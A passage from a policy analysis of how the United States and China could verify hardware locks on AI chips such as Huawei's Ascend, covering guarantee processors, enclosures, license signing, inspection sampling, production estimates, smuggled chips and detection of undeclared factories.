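Another option is to give every device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that follow the same specification. All data passes through both, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. If China rigs its processor to ignore an expired license, the American one still blocks the Ascend. An American processor rigged to leak Chinese secrets would produce output that doesn't match the Chinese processor's, so the device would lock down.

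This protects both sides against a lock that permits too much. It protects the owner much less well against a lock that stops the chip for no good reason, since either processor can do that by disagreeing. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk of sabotage in a footnote, but it would probably be China's main objection. Under a mutual veto, Washington could also stop the chips by refusing to sign, but that would take up to three months and everyone would know who did it. A rigged processor could stop them at once and make the stoppage look like a fault.

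With three processors and a majority vote, one rigged processor couldn't stop the device by itself. The third processor would have to come from a manufacturer that neither side controls, because a side that supplied two of the three could decide every vote.

Aarne and Petrie roughly estimate that this redundancy might raise spending on security measures from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent. At Epoch AI's assumed $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, that would add $1,000 per chip, or $320 million for the 320,000 it expects Huawei to make in 2026. Petrie and Aarne guess that data center owners could accept up to 20 percent if their government were committed to the project, so cost would probably not be the deciding factor.

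A harder problem is that both states must trust the enclosure around whatever compares the two outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. But an accelerator can give off a lot of heat (up to 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200), and each extra layer makes that heat harder to remove.

### Why the blocs could swap enclosures but not processors

Each bloc could instead make the enclosures for the other's chips. American enclosures would go around Ascend chips in China, and Chinese ones around Nvidia chips in Virginia. Each manufacturer would then have a strong reason to make its enclosures well, because they would guard against the other side.

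An enclosure only has to reveal or resist tampering. It doesn't need to read the data the chip processes or receive messages from the country that made the enclosure. China could keep an American enclosure in its own building, cut off from any outside signal, and most backdoors would then be of little use to Washington. This is why Aarne and Petrie consider the swap promising for enclosures.

A guarantee processor can't be isolated like this because it has to have access to the accelerator's traffic, accept licenses signed abroad and be able to stop the chip. An American processor inside an Ascend would regularly receive messages from Washington and could shut the chip down. Aarne and Petrie reject the swap here because a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism might let its maker restrict the other side's chips in unexpected ways.

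Swapping also works better for tamper-evident enclosures than for tamper-responsive ones. A tamper-evident enclosure has no control over the chip, so China would lose little by accepting an American one. To accept a tamper-responsive enclosure, which can destroy the chip, China would have to believe that it could never do so by mistake or on American command. Isolating the device reduces that worry but does not remove it. Swapped enclosures therefore work well for locks that prove past use, which need only tamper evidence, but only partly for a mutual veto.

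Aarne and Petrie recommend mixing the approaches. For an Ascend chip, the best mixture is probably an American-made enclosure around a guarantee processor whose design is open and jointly reviewed. A second processor from the other bloc would help if China could tolerate the risk of sabotage.

### Where the lock would go on an Ascend

Petrie and Aarne work mostly with Nvidia hardware, so applying their options to an Ascend chip is partly guesswork. The lock could go in the logic die, beside the die in the same package, or on the circuit board.

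A lock inside the logic die is the hardest for the chip's owner to remove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal to scatter 10,000 off switches across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors and its own license check. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an Nvidia H100. This protects well against a dishonest owner if the manufacturer is honest. But an Ascend's manufacturer and owner are on the same side, so American inspectors would have to check thousands of switches in a die made by SMIC.

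Putting the guarantee processor on a separate small die would avoid this. The two states could have it made under joint supervision and ship it to a packaging firm such as JCET, which would mount it next to the Ascend's logic and memory. Huawei would need to redesign the package and disclose how its chips communicate. Inspectors would also have to make sure nobody swapped in a different die during packaging.

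The third place is the network card, which links an accelerator to the rest of the data center. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most promising part for outsiders to modify, because owners can replace it and all traffic to the wider network passes through it. The card can work without details of the accelerator's internal design, so Huawei would have less to reveal. Encrypting this network traffic on an H100 would take about 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, compared with 11 percent for encrypting everything that moves in and out of its memory.

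The card can't monitor all the traffic between chips. In Nvidia's racks, 72 chips exchange data over faster links that bypass it. If Huawei's CloudMatrix works similarly, 384 Ascends could do a great deal together without the lock detecting it. The enclosure would then have to surround the whole system, which would make repairs difficult. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a sealed system of 384 chips would have an interruption about every five days, compared with one about every five years for a single sealed chip. Many interruptions need only a restart, and the builder could include spare chips and leave failed ones in place. But inspectors would still have to attend every repair that breaks a seal.

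### Watching the cables instead

If no processor is trustworthy enough, the two states could try a method that doesn't depend on a trusted one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique can sufficiently assure a chip's integrity against a highly capable adversary.

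The device computes a hash of each message that enters or leaves it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the message does. The foreign inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner stores the messages. The inspectors can later pick some hashes and require the owner to submit the matching messages to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and compares the results without showing the data to the inspectors.

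Both sides can trust the device largely because of its simple optics. A passive splitter gives the owner a copy of the light that carries the hashes to the inspectors, so the owner can see that nothing else is leaving. The device also rewrites unused fields in the network traffic and evens out the timing of that traffic, since the owner could hide messages in either. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them so that neither can choose the result.

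The great advantage of this device for rival-made chips is that nobody has to put an American part in an Ascend or look inside one. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the building, but it doesn't prevent the computation. It also works only if inspectors have made sure there are no other cables or hidden transmitters. It could replace a lock that proves past use, but not one that gives either government a veto.

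### Who signs, and for how long

Whatever hardware the two states choose, they also have to agree on rules for the keys. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that hold the license provider's public key in memory that nobody can change. This stops China from replacing the American key later, but it also prevents the United States from replacing the key on millions of chips if a spy steals the matching private key.

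Aarne and Petrie suggest that every state with approval rights sign each change to the rules, so that any of them can block it. Compulsory updates could come about once a month at first, while engineers are still finding faults, and every three months after that. A license can also state the oldest firmware version it allows. If engineers discover a flaw, some chips may keep running the flawed version until their current license ends, so short license terms are better for security.

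For political stability, licenses should be long, because a refusal to renew them then takes effect more slowly. Short licenses would also make routine work harder. With 10 million locked chips and 90-day licenses, each signing office would have to process about 111,000 renewals a day. Computers could handle that, and a one-way data link could bring licenses into isolated facilities without letting anything out. But with one-week licenses, an ordinary failure at a signing office would become an international incident much faster.

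Aarne and Petrie propose that if the approvers can't agree on a new update, a smaller number of them could extend the old one. This works best with several approvers. With only two, an extension would require either one signature, which removes the veto, or both, which restores it in full. Adding a third approver would create a middle option, but any two could then overrule the other.

Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose both governments approve a stricter rule, and one secretly signs an extension of the old rule for some of its own data centers. The chips there can't detect that a newer rule exists. Each government could require chips to report their firmware version, but the cheater might claim that the chips that didn't report were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each government's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't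 issue conflicting approvals, but they leave the details to future research.

### A mutual veto with 90-day licenses

In one scenario, the United States and China have locked all their chips, every chip needs both countries' signatures every 90 days, and renewals are spread evenly over that period. China then finds a way around the lock and secretly unlocks its Ascend chips. Once it is ready, it stops signing licenses for American chips.

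On day 0 every American chip still works. On day t the share still running is 1 − t/90. If the United States began with r times as much computing power as China, it falls behind when r(1 − t/90) drops below 1, which happens on day

t = 90(1 − 1/r)

With a two-to-one lead, that is day 45. With ten to one it is day 81, and with forty to one, roughly the ratio of the two countries' estimated output in 2026, it is day 88. A bigger lead adds little time because every license has run out by day 90. China wouldn't need to free all its chips, since any working chips would put it ahead on day 90.

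Washington might not notice the trick at first. It would refuse to sign for the Ascends in response and expect Chinese data centers to shut down on the same schedule, so the standoff could look like hard bargaining that hurt both sides equally. By day 45 about half of China's chips should have stopped, and American intelligence would have some chance of seeing from power use or heat that they were still running. But by then half of America's chips would be down. Even unlocked chips ordered from TSMC on day 0 would take three months to make and would arrive only as the last licenses ran out.

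The United States could do the same to China, and with its larger stock of chips it would have more to gain right away. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of falling so far behind could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states. They think slow, physical tampering would be less alarming than a software flaw that unlocks a whole fleet at once. Petrie and Aarne estimate that stealing a model might require compromising only one device, while unlocking a fleet could require modifying thousands or millions. An enclosure that makes each chip slow and expensive to open therefore helps a lot, unless attackers can bypass it through the firmware.

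The two states could also limit what the veto covers. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that a chip needs only for particular actions, such as very large training runs. Aarne and Petrie would apply the veto to chips for research and let chips that serve customers fall back on basic permitted uses. A refusal would then halt the development of new models, but hospitals and banks could keep using their existing ones. But Aarne and Petrie expect this fallback to be very hard to build in early versions, and because it would be designed to be irrevocable, the states couldn't easily repair a flaw in it.

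For a first agreement, a veto over all computing looks too dangerous, whatever the license length. A state with any doubt about the other side's locks would be risking its entire fleet on them.

### Watching a foreign factory

To trust locks on Ascends, American inspectors would need to follow each lock from the plant that makes the guarantee processors to the Chinese line that installs them, and then to the testing laboratories. Aarne and Petrie propose that each major bloc keep someone on site at all times, with cameras and strict entry controls. The processor plant's machines could be set to make only the agreed design unless an inspector authorizes something else.

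Every finished processor would go through automatic tests by somebody other than its manufacturer. Chance would decide which laboratory received it, so that a factory with an accomplice in one laboratory couldn't send its bad parts there. Couriers would carry the parts in tamper-evident packaging. From the completed devices, inspectors would draw a small random sample for much closer study:

- They feed the device both normal and malformed inputs to see whether it behaves as specified.
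- They tamper with it to check that it disables itself.
- They take detailed images of the chip and compare them with the design. Because this is expensive, they might do it for only part of the sample.

Some of the proposed safeguards would do little in China. Aarne and Petrie want buyers to receive randomly chosen devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy a compromised batch. This works against a dishonest company, but if Beijing has compromised some Ascends and nearly all Ascends stay in China, it matters little which Chinese company gets them. Background checks on factory staff for links to intelligence agencies would also help little when the host government is the suspect.

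Who picks the sample also matters. Chinese officials can avoid the doctored devices, while Americans might select chips to learn about Huawei's technology. The two sides could generate the selection together, as they would the random numbers in Cankaya and colleagues' network device.

A signature test would show whether a chip accepts a real American license, but not whether it also accepts a secret Chinese one, so inspectors would still have to examine the circuits. That would be easier if China didn't make the guarantee processors. They are much simpler than accelerators, and an older factory in a country acceptable to both sides could probably produce them. For this purpose, American inspectors would then need access to the Chinese line where workers attach these processors to the accelerators, but not to SMIC's most sensitive factories. These inspections would not address accelerators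 that never reach that line.

Checks would have to continue after installation. Aarne and Petrie suggest random visits to look for broken seals, cameras that can't see what the chips are computing, and logs of when each device loses power. Operators would have to explain any gaps in the logs.

### What testing one chip in a thousand can find

Suppose inspectors test a fraction p of all devices and China has doctored n of them. Each doctored device escapes selection with probability 1 − p, so the chance of selecting at least one is

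P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 doctored devices and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one is 63 percent, as in the earlier assembly-line example. Aarne and Petrie reach the same figure, but their footnote wrongly describes the formula as the chance that none is sampled, which is about 37 percent.

| Doctored devices | Caught when testing 1 in 1,000 | Caught when testing 1 in 100 |
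|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | over 99.9% |

If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips a year, inspectors would test 1,500 of them at a rate of 1 in 1,000, or 15,000 at 1 in 100. The right rate depends on how many unlocked chips would be dangerous. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. An Ascend 950 has about half an H100's computing power, so a similar run would take about 4,100 of them. If that many chips were unlocked, testing 1 in 1,000 would have a 98 percent chance of catching at least one. The largest training runs in 2026 need far more chips. Sampling would therefore probably detect a secret training fleet, but it would almost always miss a handful of chips doctored to steal a model.

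These figures assume that testers recognize every doctored device they receive. If they recognize only half, China could doctor about 6,000 devices before the chance of discovery reached 95 percent. If they recognize one in ten, it could doctor about 30,000. Such low rates are possible because the attacks covered in the survey by Ilhan and colleagues include changes to the chemical doping of the silicon, which may leave the visible layout intact. And if the approved design itself contains a flaw, chips with that flaw will pass because they match the design.

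Aarne and Petrie believe that even imperfect oversight would probably make the factory a harder target than the data center. This seems right for large numbers of chips, because a cheater would have to get past the on-site staff, the testers and the random sampling. Their argument is weaker for China than for a private company, because a government that controls the building, the workers and the police could attack several of these safeguards at once.

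### How ready the hardware is

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness and concluded that the ones most needed for treaties were the least mature. Counting a chip's operations in secure hardware still required research, and Ansari cites earlier work that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Existing H100s have counters that record operations and memory use, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Nobody has published how much an accelerator would slow down if all its traffic went through a guarantee processor.

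Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that locks should be ready for large-scale use by 2027. The only working prototype they mention measures power consumption. They also think state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more hopeful about a version that could be added to existing chips. The table applies the published estimates to a serious program starting in October 2026.

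| What would be ready | Estimated time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One add-on design, built and tested (Scher and Thiergart) | under 2 years | by late 2028 |
| Add-on or firmware lock in use, if integration is easy (Petrie and Aarne) | 2 to 4 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| Built-in lock on most chips used for leading models (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7 to 7.9 years | 2030 to 2034 |
| On-chip operation counting in widespread use (Ansari) | 5.5 to 8 years | 2032 to 2034 |

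The estimates are not independent, because Ansari takes the operation-counting figures from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. They also depend on help from the chipmakers and draw on Nvidia's product cycles. Huawei might need more time because it is already struggling to make enough chips, or less if Beijing ordered it to cooperate. If the later dates are right, built-in locks would come too late for the Ascend 960 and 970 and might appear only on the generations planned for 2029 and 2030.

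Ansari argues that these systems should make tampering visible but need not be tamper-proof, just as international nuclear inspectors try to detect cheating rather than make it impossible. That standard is realistic for a lock that proves how a chip was used. A mutual veto needs more than tamper detection, and nobody has shown that an enclosure on an accelerator can withstand a government with unlimited access to it.

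Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors with seals and cameras could start work long before anyone finished a guarantee processor. A first agreement on Ascend chips would probably have to depend on people in the data centers, with hardware taking over some of their work as it improved.

### Chips already in use

Even if every new chip had a lock starting tomorrow, both countries would still own many chips without one. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and government registers. They expect most chips to be easy to find because a few large companies hold them. Some would then be sent back to have locks added.

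The least disruptive retrofit is new firmware, but on an Ascend chip Huawei would have to sign it. Replacing the network card gives the other side more control, and a sealed enclosure around the rack or tray makes the card harder to bypass. None of these measures can show whether an owner altered a chip before its retrofit, so inspectors would need to sample old chips as well as new ones. The United States has many more chips to retrofit, and Beijing would have reason to delay its own retrofit until the Americans had made progress.

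For old chips that aren't worth the trouble of a more complex lock, Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler restriction. Technicians would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and only a very slow connection to the outside. A group could still answer text questions, which requires moving little data in and out, but it couldn't contribute efficiently to a large training run, which requires groups to constantly exchange huge amounts of data. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code.

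This would work on both older Ascend 910Cs and Nvidia chips, and it needs only small changes to existing equipment. It limits what the chips can do without giving the other government any power to switch them off. Aarne and Petrie think gaming chips could probably stay outside the system, as long as somebody watched for bulk purchases.

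## Checking for undeclared factories, chips and data centers

Testing declared chips, however thoroughly, can't detect undeclared ones. Suppose Huawei sends 1.4 million Ascends through the inspected line and makes another 100,000 at an undeclared factory. Every tested chip could pass, and China would still have 100,000 accelerators that run without an American signature.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an inspection system has two jobs. It must confirm that each side used its declared computing as claimed, and it must rule out undeclared computing, whether in a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The second job is harder, since no single observation can prove that a factory doesn't exist.

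### What each side can see of the other

Public information makes it possible to estimate how many American-designed chips are made. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers and reports its revenue by process generation. Epoch AI divides that revenue by estimated wafer prices and adds other manufacturers' share, for an estimate of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the chips of 2025. Its memory estimate starts from Micron's public statements about the size of the HBM market. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's chief executive has said publicly that the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025. An analyst in Beijing can read all of this, and customs records in several countries list cross-border shipments of finished servers.

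Washington has much less information to work with. SMIC publishes its revenue, but its advanced lines make phone chips as well as Ascends, so analysts can't work out Ascend production from its revenue alone. Epoch AI therefore estimates production from the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For smuggled HBM, it uses the monthly revenue filings of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China. It treats any revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

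Huawei sometimes discloses figures that help estimate its chip production. In September 2026 it said that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from the Ascend 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If the claim is true and each super-node is a CloudMatrix with 384 chips, Huawei has made at least 384,000 910Cs. This is a useful minimum, but the disclosure gives no maximum.

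China, by contrast, can estimate total American production fairly well but not where all the chips go. Its inspectors can't readily enter factories in Taiwan, whose government has strong reasons to keep them out. The big American cloud companies also design chips for their own use, so there may be no sale to record. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimates in a note that Google's in-house chips account for roughly 13 percent of American production, but the Institute had to infer this share from the packaging capacity that TSMC gives to Broadcom, Google's design partner. Washington would also want to leave chips in classified facilities off any list, and if it did, Beijing would claim the same exemption for its military.

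The same percentage error would also leave far more computing power uncounted on the American side. If Beijing missed 5 percent of the American-designed chips in the Institute's 2026 figure, it would overlook about 345,000 B300-equivalents, more than the 232,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's entire annual output.

### Why estimates of Huawei's output differ

In an online debate about a deal in which both countries would destroy chips, one participant thought intelligence agencies could easily count the other side's chips to within 5 percent, because companies keep ordinary records and won't start hiding chips until late. Another replied that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by 50 percent, and doubted that either government would do better than independent researchers in the next few years.

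The second participant also pointed out that mistakes matter more when the cuts are deep. If a state wants to leave its rival with 10 percent of its chips but overlooks another 5 percent, the rival keeps 50 percent more chips than intended. Locking every known chip is the extreme case, because only the overlooked chips still run after the licenses expire.

The 50 percent gap came from a chart by the Institute for Progress, and it probably refers to dies rather than finished chips. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, which summarizes Bloomberg's report, gives a maximum of 1 million Ascend dies for 2025. Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, put shipments at 805,000 Ascends, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Each 910C contains two dies, so if the rest were single-die 910Bs, SemiAnalysis's total is about 1.46 million dies, nearly 50 percent above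 Bloomberg's maximum.

The gap is even wider for finished 910Cs. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025) reports that Huawei plans to make about 600,000 in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports another estimate, from a Commerce Department official's testimony to Congress. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports one from the bank Mizuho.

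| Source of the estimate | Ascends in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, via Wccftech | 200,000 or fewer | production capacity |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, via Council on Foreign Relations | 300,000 to 400,000 | planned production |
| Bloomberg, via Bloomberg Law | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Mizuho, via TechNode | 700,000 | shipments, including older models |
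| Epoch AI | 800,000 | finished chips |
| SemiAnalysis, by Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | shipments, including dies from TSMC |

Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to count, since a capacity figure may leave out stockpiled dies. Errors also add to the disagreement. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but Patel and colleagues explicitly reject the 200,000 figure. The Council may have used their forecast that Chinese HBM would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

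Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both start from a Chinese stockpile of about 13 million memory stacks, so the close match between their estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Intelligence agencies surely know things these analysts don't. But the only official American figure in the table is a quarter of the highest estimates, so a claim of 5 percent accuracy needs better support than anyone has offered in public.

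### Chips that China has already hidden

Smuggled American chips are the best available test of whether outsiders can find accelerators that their owners want to hide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power at the time, and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

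Epoch AI reached this number in two ways. The first tracks chips leaving legal supply chains. Epoch AI added up alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected smuggling. The second estimates sales on the Chinese black market. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers.

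The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The medians are roughly similar, but both estimates have very wide ranges and may be based partly on the same shipments. An earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, but it builds on a CNAS estimate that Epoch AI also uses.

Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI estimates this share at 10 to 80 percent in its main text (10 to 60 in a footnote), with a median of about 25 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each chip in a confirmed case therefore represents ten smuggled chips if the share is 10 percent, but only 1.25 if it is 80 percent. Two sets of allegations, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90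 percent of the 282,000.

A Chinese declaration would have to include these chips. Their owners broke American law to get them, or bought them from someone who did, so they would have good reason to hide them. The United States would probably have to promise not to punish owners who declare them, which would be awkward while it is prosecuting the sellers.

### Declarations and registers

Formal checking would begin with each state declaring its accelerators, with their serial numbers, owners and locations, and the factories that make them. Neither side would trust the other's declaration, but it would commit each state to specific numbers, so finding one undeclared warehouse of accelerators would be enough to show a violation.

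Stocks of parts belong on the list too, because a state could assemble accelerators from an undeclared stock without running a factory, and dies take up very little room. Stocks can also grow quickly. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in the month between the announcement of American controls and the deadline.

The factory register looks easier, since advanced chip factories are huge and few. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, relies on this. The notes to its Article VI, on the website If Anyone Builds It, say that perhaps two or three plants can run the TSMC process behind most AI chips. They suggest monitoring EUV machines, the production of HBM and logic dies, packaging, testing and server assembly.

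That works well for the leader's supply chain but much less well for China's. SMIC has no EUV machines to monitor, so a register would have to cover the older DUV machines. Huawei is also building its own factory network, which SemiAnalysis describes as partly made up of shell companies. Patel and colleagues say Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, becoming the world's fourth-largest buyer.

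Even known factories can be hard to define. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes two SMIC plants joined by an overhead track that carries wafers. American export rules treat the plants as separate and restrict only one, though they effectively operate as one factory. An arms-control register would have to list connected clean rooms as one site, regardless of who legally owns them.

Lithography machines are probably the best thing to register. Each one is large, expensive and individually numbered, and a factory can't make advanced chips without them. ASML could tell inspectors which machines it sold, though some may have moved since. Patel and colleagues warn that the Netherlands and Japan don't control re-exports from third countries the way the United States does. No foreign seller has records of the immersion machines China builds itself. At the planned rate of five a year this gap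 is small, but it will grow, so a register that starts in 2027 would be much more complete than one that starts in 2035.

Article VI sets stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Treaty members could normally buy AI chips from each other because the draft presumes approval for those sales, but it makes no such presumption for the equipment. According to the notes, chips last only a few years, whereas a factory can keep producing for many. MIRI worries that a country could join the treaty, use its membership to build a supply chain, and then leave.

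This reasoning applies even more strongly to a reciprocal lock, because how long a state needs to escape the lock depends on its factories. But China already has the supply chain that Article VI is supposed to prevent, so the rule could at most slow its growth. Beijing would see a freeze on equipment as an attempt to preserve its disadvantage, and might demand a limit on TSMC's expansion in return.

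### Matching wafers, memory and packages

An accelerator's logic dies, memory and packaging usually come from different companies, so inspectors can compare the companies' records. If SMIC reports enough dies for 100,000 chips and the packaging firms report 120,000 packages, some company has either used old stock or left something out of its records.

Outsiders have already done this kind of check. Bloomberg reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is the basis of one of Epoch AI's two biggest cases. A mismatch doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

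HBM has been the most useful thing to track because China has so little of it. The MIRI notes also list large amounts of HBM among the features that distinguish AI chips from others, such as phone chips. Huawei has since made this test less reliable by using slower memory in its 950PRs, which make up half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026. An inspector who tracked only HBM would miss all of them. In 2025, Patel and colleagues had instead expected the HBM shortage to hold Huawei below a million chips in 2026, and wrote that slower memory would not suit leading language models or large-scale use.

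### A factory that hides 5 percent of its wafers

If a Chinese factory started 10,000 wafers a month for Ascend chips (a size assumed for illustration) and reported 9,500, it would hide 500 wafers a month. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters, the size in the Ascend 950, so the hidden wafers would carry about 70,000 dies.

Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a yield of about 20 percent for fully functional chips at SMIC, and industry sources who told CSIS that 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging. Those figures are for older chips, so applying them here is a guess. At these rates, the factory gets 14,000 good dies a month, enough for 7,000 two-die packages, of which 5,250 work. Over a year, that is 63,000 undeclared Ascends, equivalent to about 31,500 H100s.

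The missing wafers would show up in several places, if inspectors had access to the records:

- Wafer suppliers would have sold the factory 500 more blank wafers a month than it reported using, though it could say it broke them or used them for tests.
- The lithography machines' logs would show exposures for 10,000 wafers.
- Packaging firms would have handled 7,000 extra packages.
- For the Ascend 950DT, which takes four stacks of HBM, memory makers would have delivered 28,000 extra stacks a month.

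The memory records would probably give the clearest signal. Sixty-three thousand 950DTs is about a quarter of the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026, so the HBM for them would be hard to hide. If the factory made 950PRs instead, the extra memory would not stand out from CXMT's ordinary production of about a quarter of a million wafers a month.

How soon the gap stands out depends on how accurate the records normally are. Suppose the factory hides a share h of its output each month and honest records are off by a random amount, typically σ, in either direction. After n months the hidden wafers add up to nh, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only to about σ√n. Inspectors who wait until the gap is three times the typical error need

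n = (3σ/h)²

months. JP Morgan's estimate of eight months from wafer to finished Ascend gives the number of hidden chips that would be ready by then.

| Typical monthly error | Months until discovery | Hidden Ascends finished |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4 | none |
| 5% | 9 | about 5,000 |
| 10% | 36 | about 147,000 |

Inspectors with good records would catch the factory before it finished any hidden chips, but with poor records they would need three years. Nobody outside SMIC seems to know which case is realistic. The formula also assumes that honest errors go in both directions. If the factory's meters always read 5 percent low, waiting longer won't help. Inspectors with only packaging and memory records would start later, because dies reach the packaging line months after the wafers enter the factory.

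A cheater could report all 10,000 wafers but claim a yield of 19 percent when the true figure is 20. That one percentage point would also hide 14,000 working dies a month, and the wafer and lithography records would still match. Public estimates of Ascend yields range from 5 to 30 percent, so an outsider couldn't detect the difference. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the rejected dies and watch the factory destroy them, or test a sample to check that they are defective.

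This assumes that the companies' records are independent. In China, the government could tell SMIC, a packaging firm and CXMT to falsify their books together. That is quite possible, but each company involved would add more people who know the secret.

### Finding a site that nobody declared

Reconciling records cannot detect a complete second supply chain outside the register, so inspectors would also need the right to visit unregistered sites. Baker and colleagues mention a rule from nuclear nonproliferation that would help, which lets other states treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Both governments would want limits on visits to unregistered sites because each could demand to see the other's weapons laboratories, so an agreement would probably ration such visits.

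Power use can also help inspectors decide where to look. The Institute for Progress lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, or almost 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If Ascends need about the same, the 63,000 hidden chips from the example would draw about 80 megawatts before cooling. A single building drawing that much power would need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. But twenty buildings of 4 megawatts each would look like ordinary businesses, and an aluminum smelter next door could mask even the single large building.

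China's smuggled chips suggest how hard undeclared chips are to find. Epoch AI had to estimate their number, 660,000 H100-equivalents, from court cases and black-market dealers, even though that many would draw over 800 megawatts at the H200's rate. Baker and colleagues class satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such methods can show in broad terms how a state is investing in computing and power, but not reliably what the computers are doing. They also assume, to be safe, that developers will soon be able to train large models across several sites with little loss, in which case small data centers would matter as much as large ones.

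For the stronger methods, Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, meant to be largely independent so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them:

1. security features inside the AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use
4. programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies.

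They say that a complete version of any layer could verify an agreement by itself. That seems optimistic for the first three layers when the data center is hidden, because someone who hides a building won't let inspectors attach sensors to it. Those three layers help mainly by making declared chips hard to divert. Finding an unknown site would depend mostly on people and intelligence.

The layers that rely on people are also the closest to ready. Their weakness, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, is that they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A secret chip factory needs suppliers and a large staff of engineers and technicians, so someone is more likely to reveal it than a few racks of chips in a basement. But a Chinese engineer who reported such a factory to a foreign inspector would take an enormous risk. Baker and colleagues discuss ways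 to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but it seems unlikely that either government would agree to strong protections.

Intelligence agencies can look for undeclared sites without an agreement, and they may know much more than they can disclose. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the American government's hold on certain Supermicro shipments and the indictment that made the case public. Under a reciprocal lock, Washington could refuse to renew China's licenses based on secret evidence, but it couldn't easily convince anyone else that it was right, and Beijing would call the accusation a pretext. Intelligence agencies could usefully pick the sites to inspect, and inspectors could then produce evidence that both sides can discuss.

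### When inspections reveal too much

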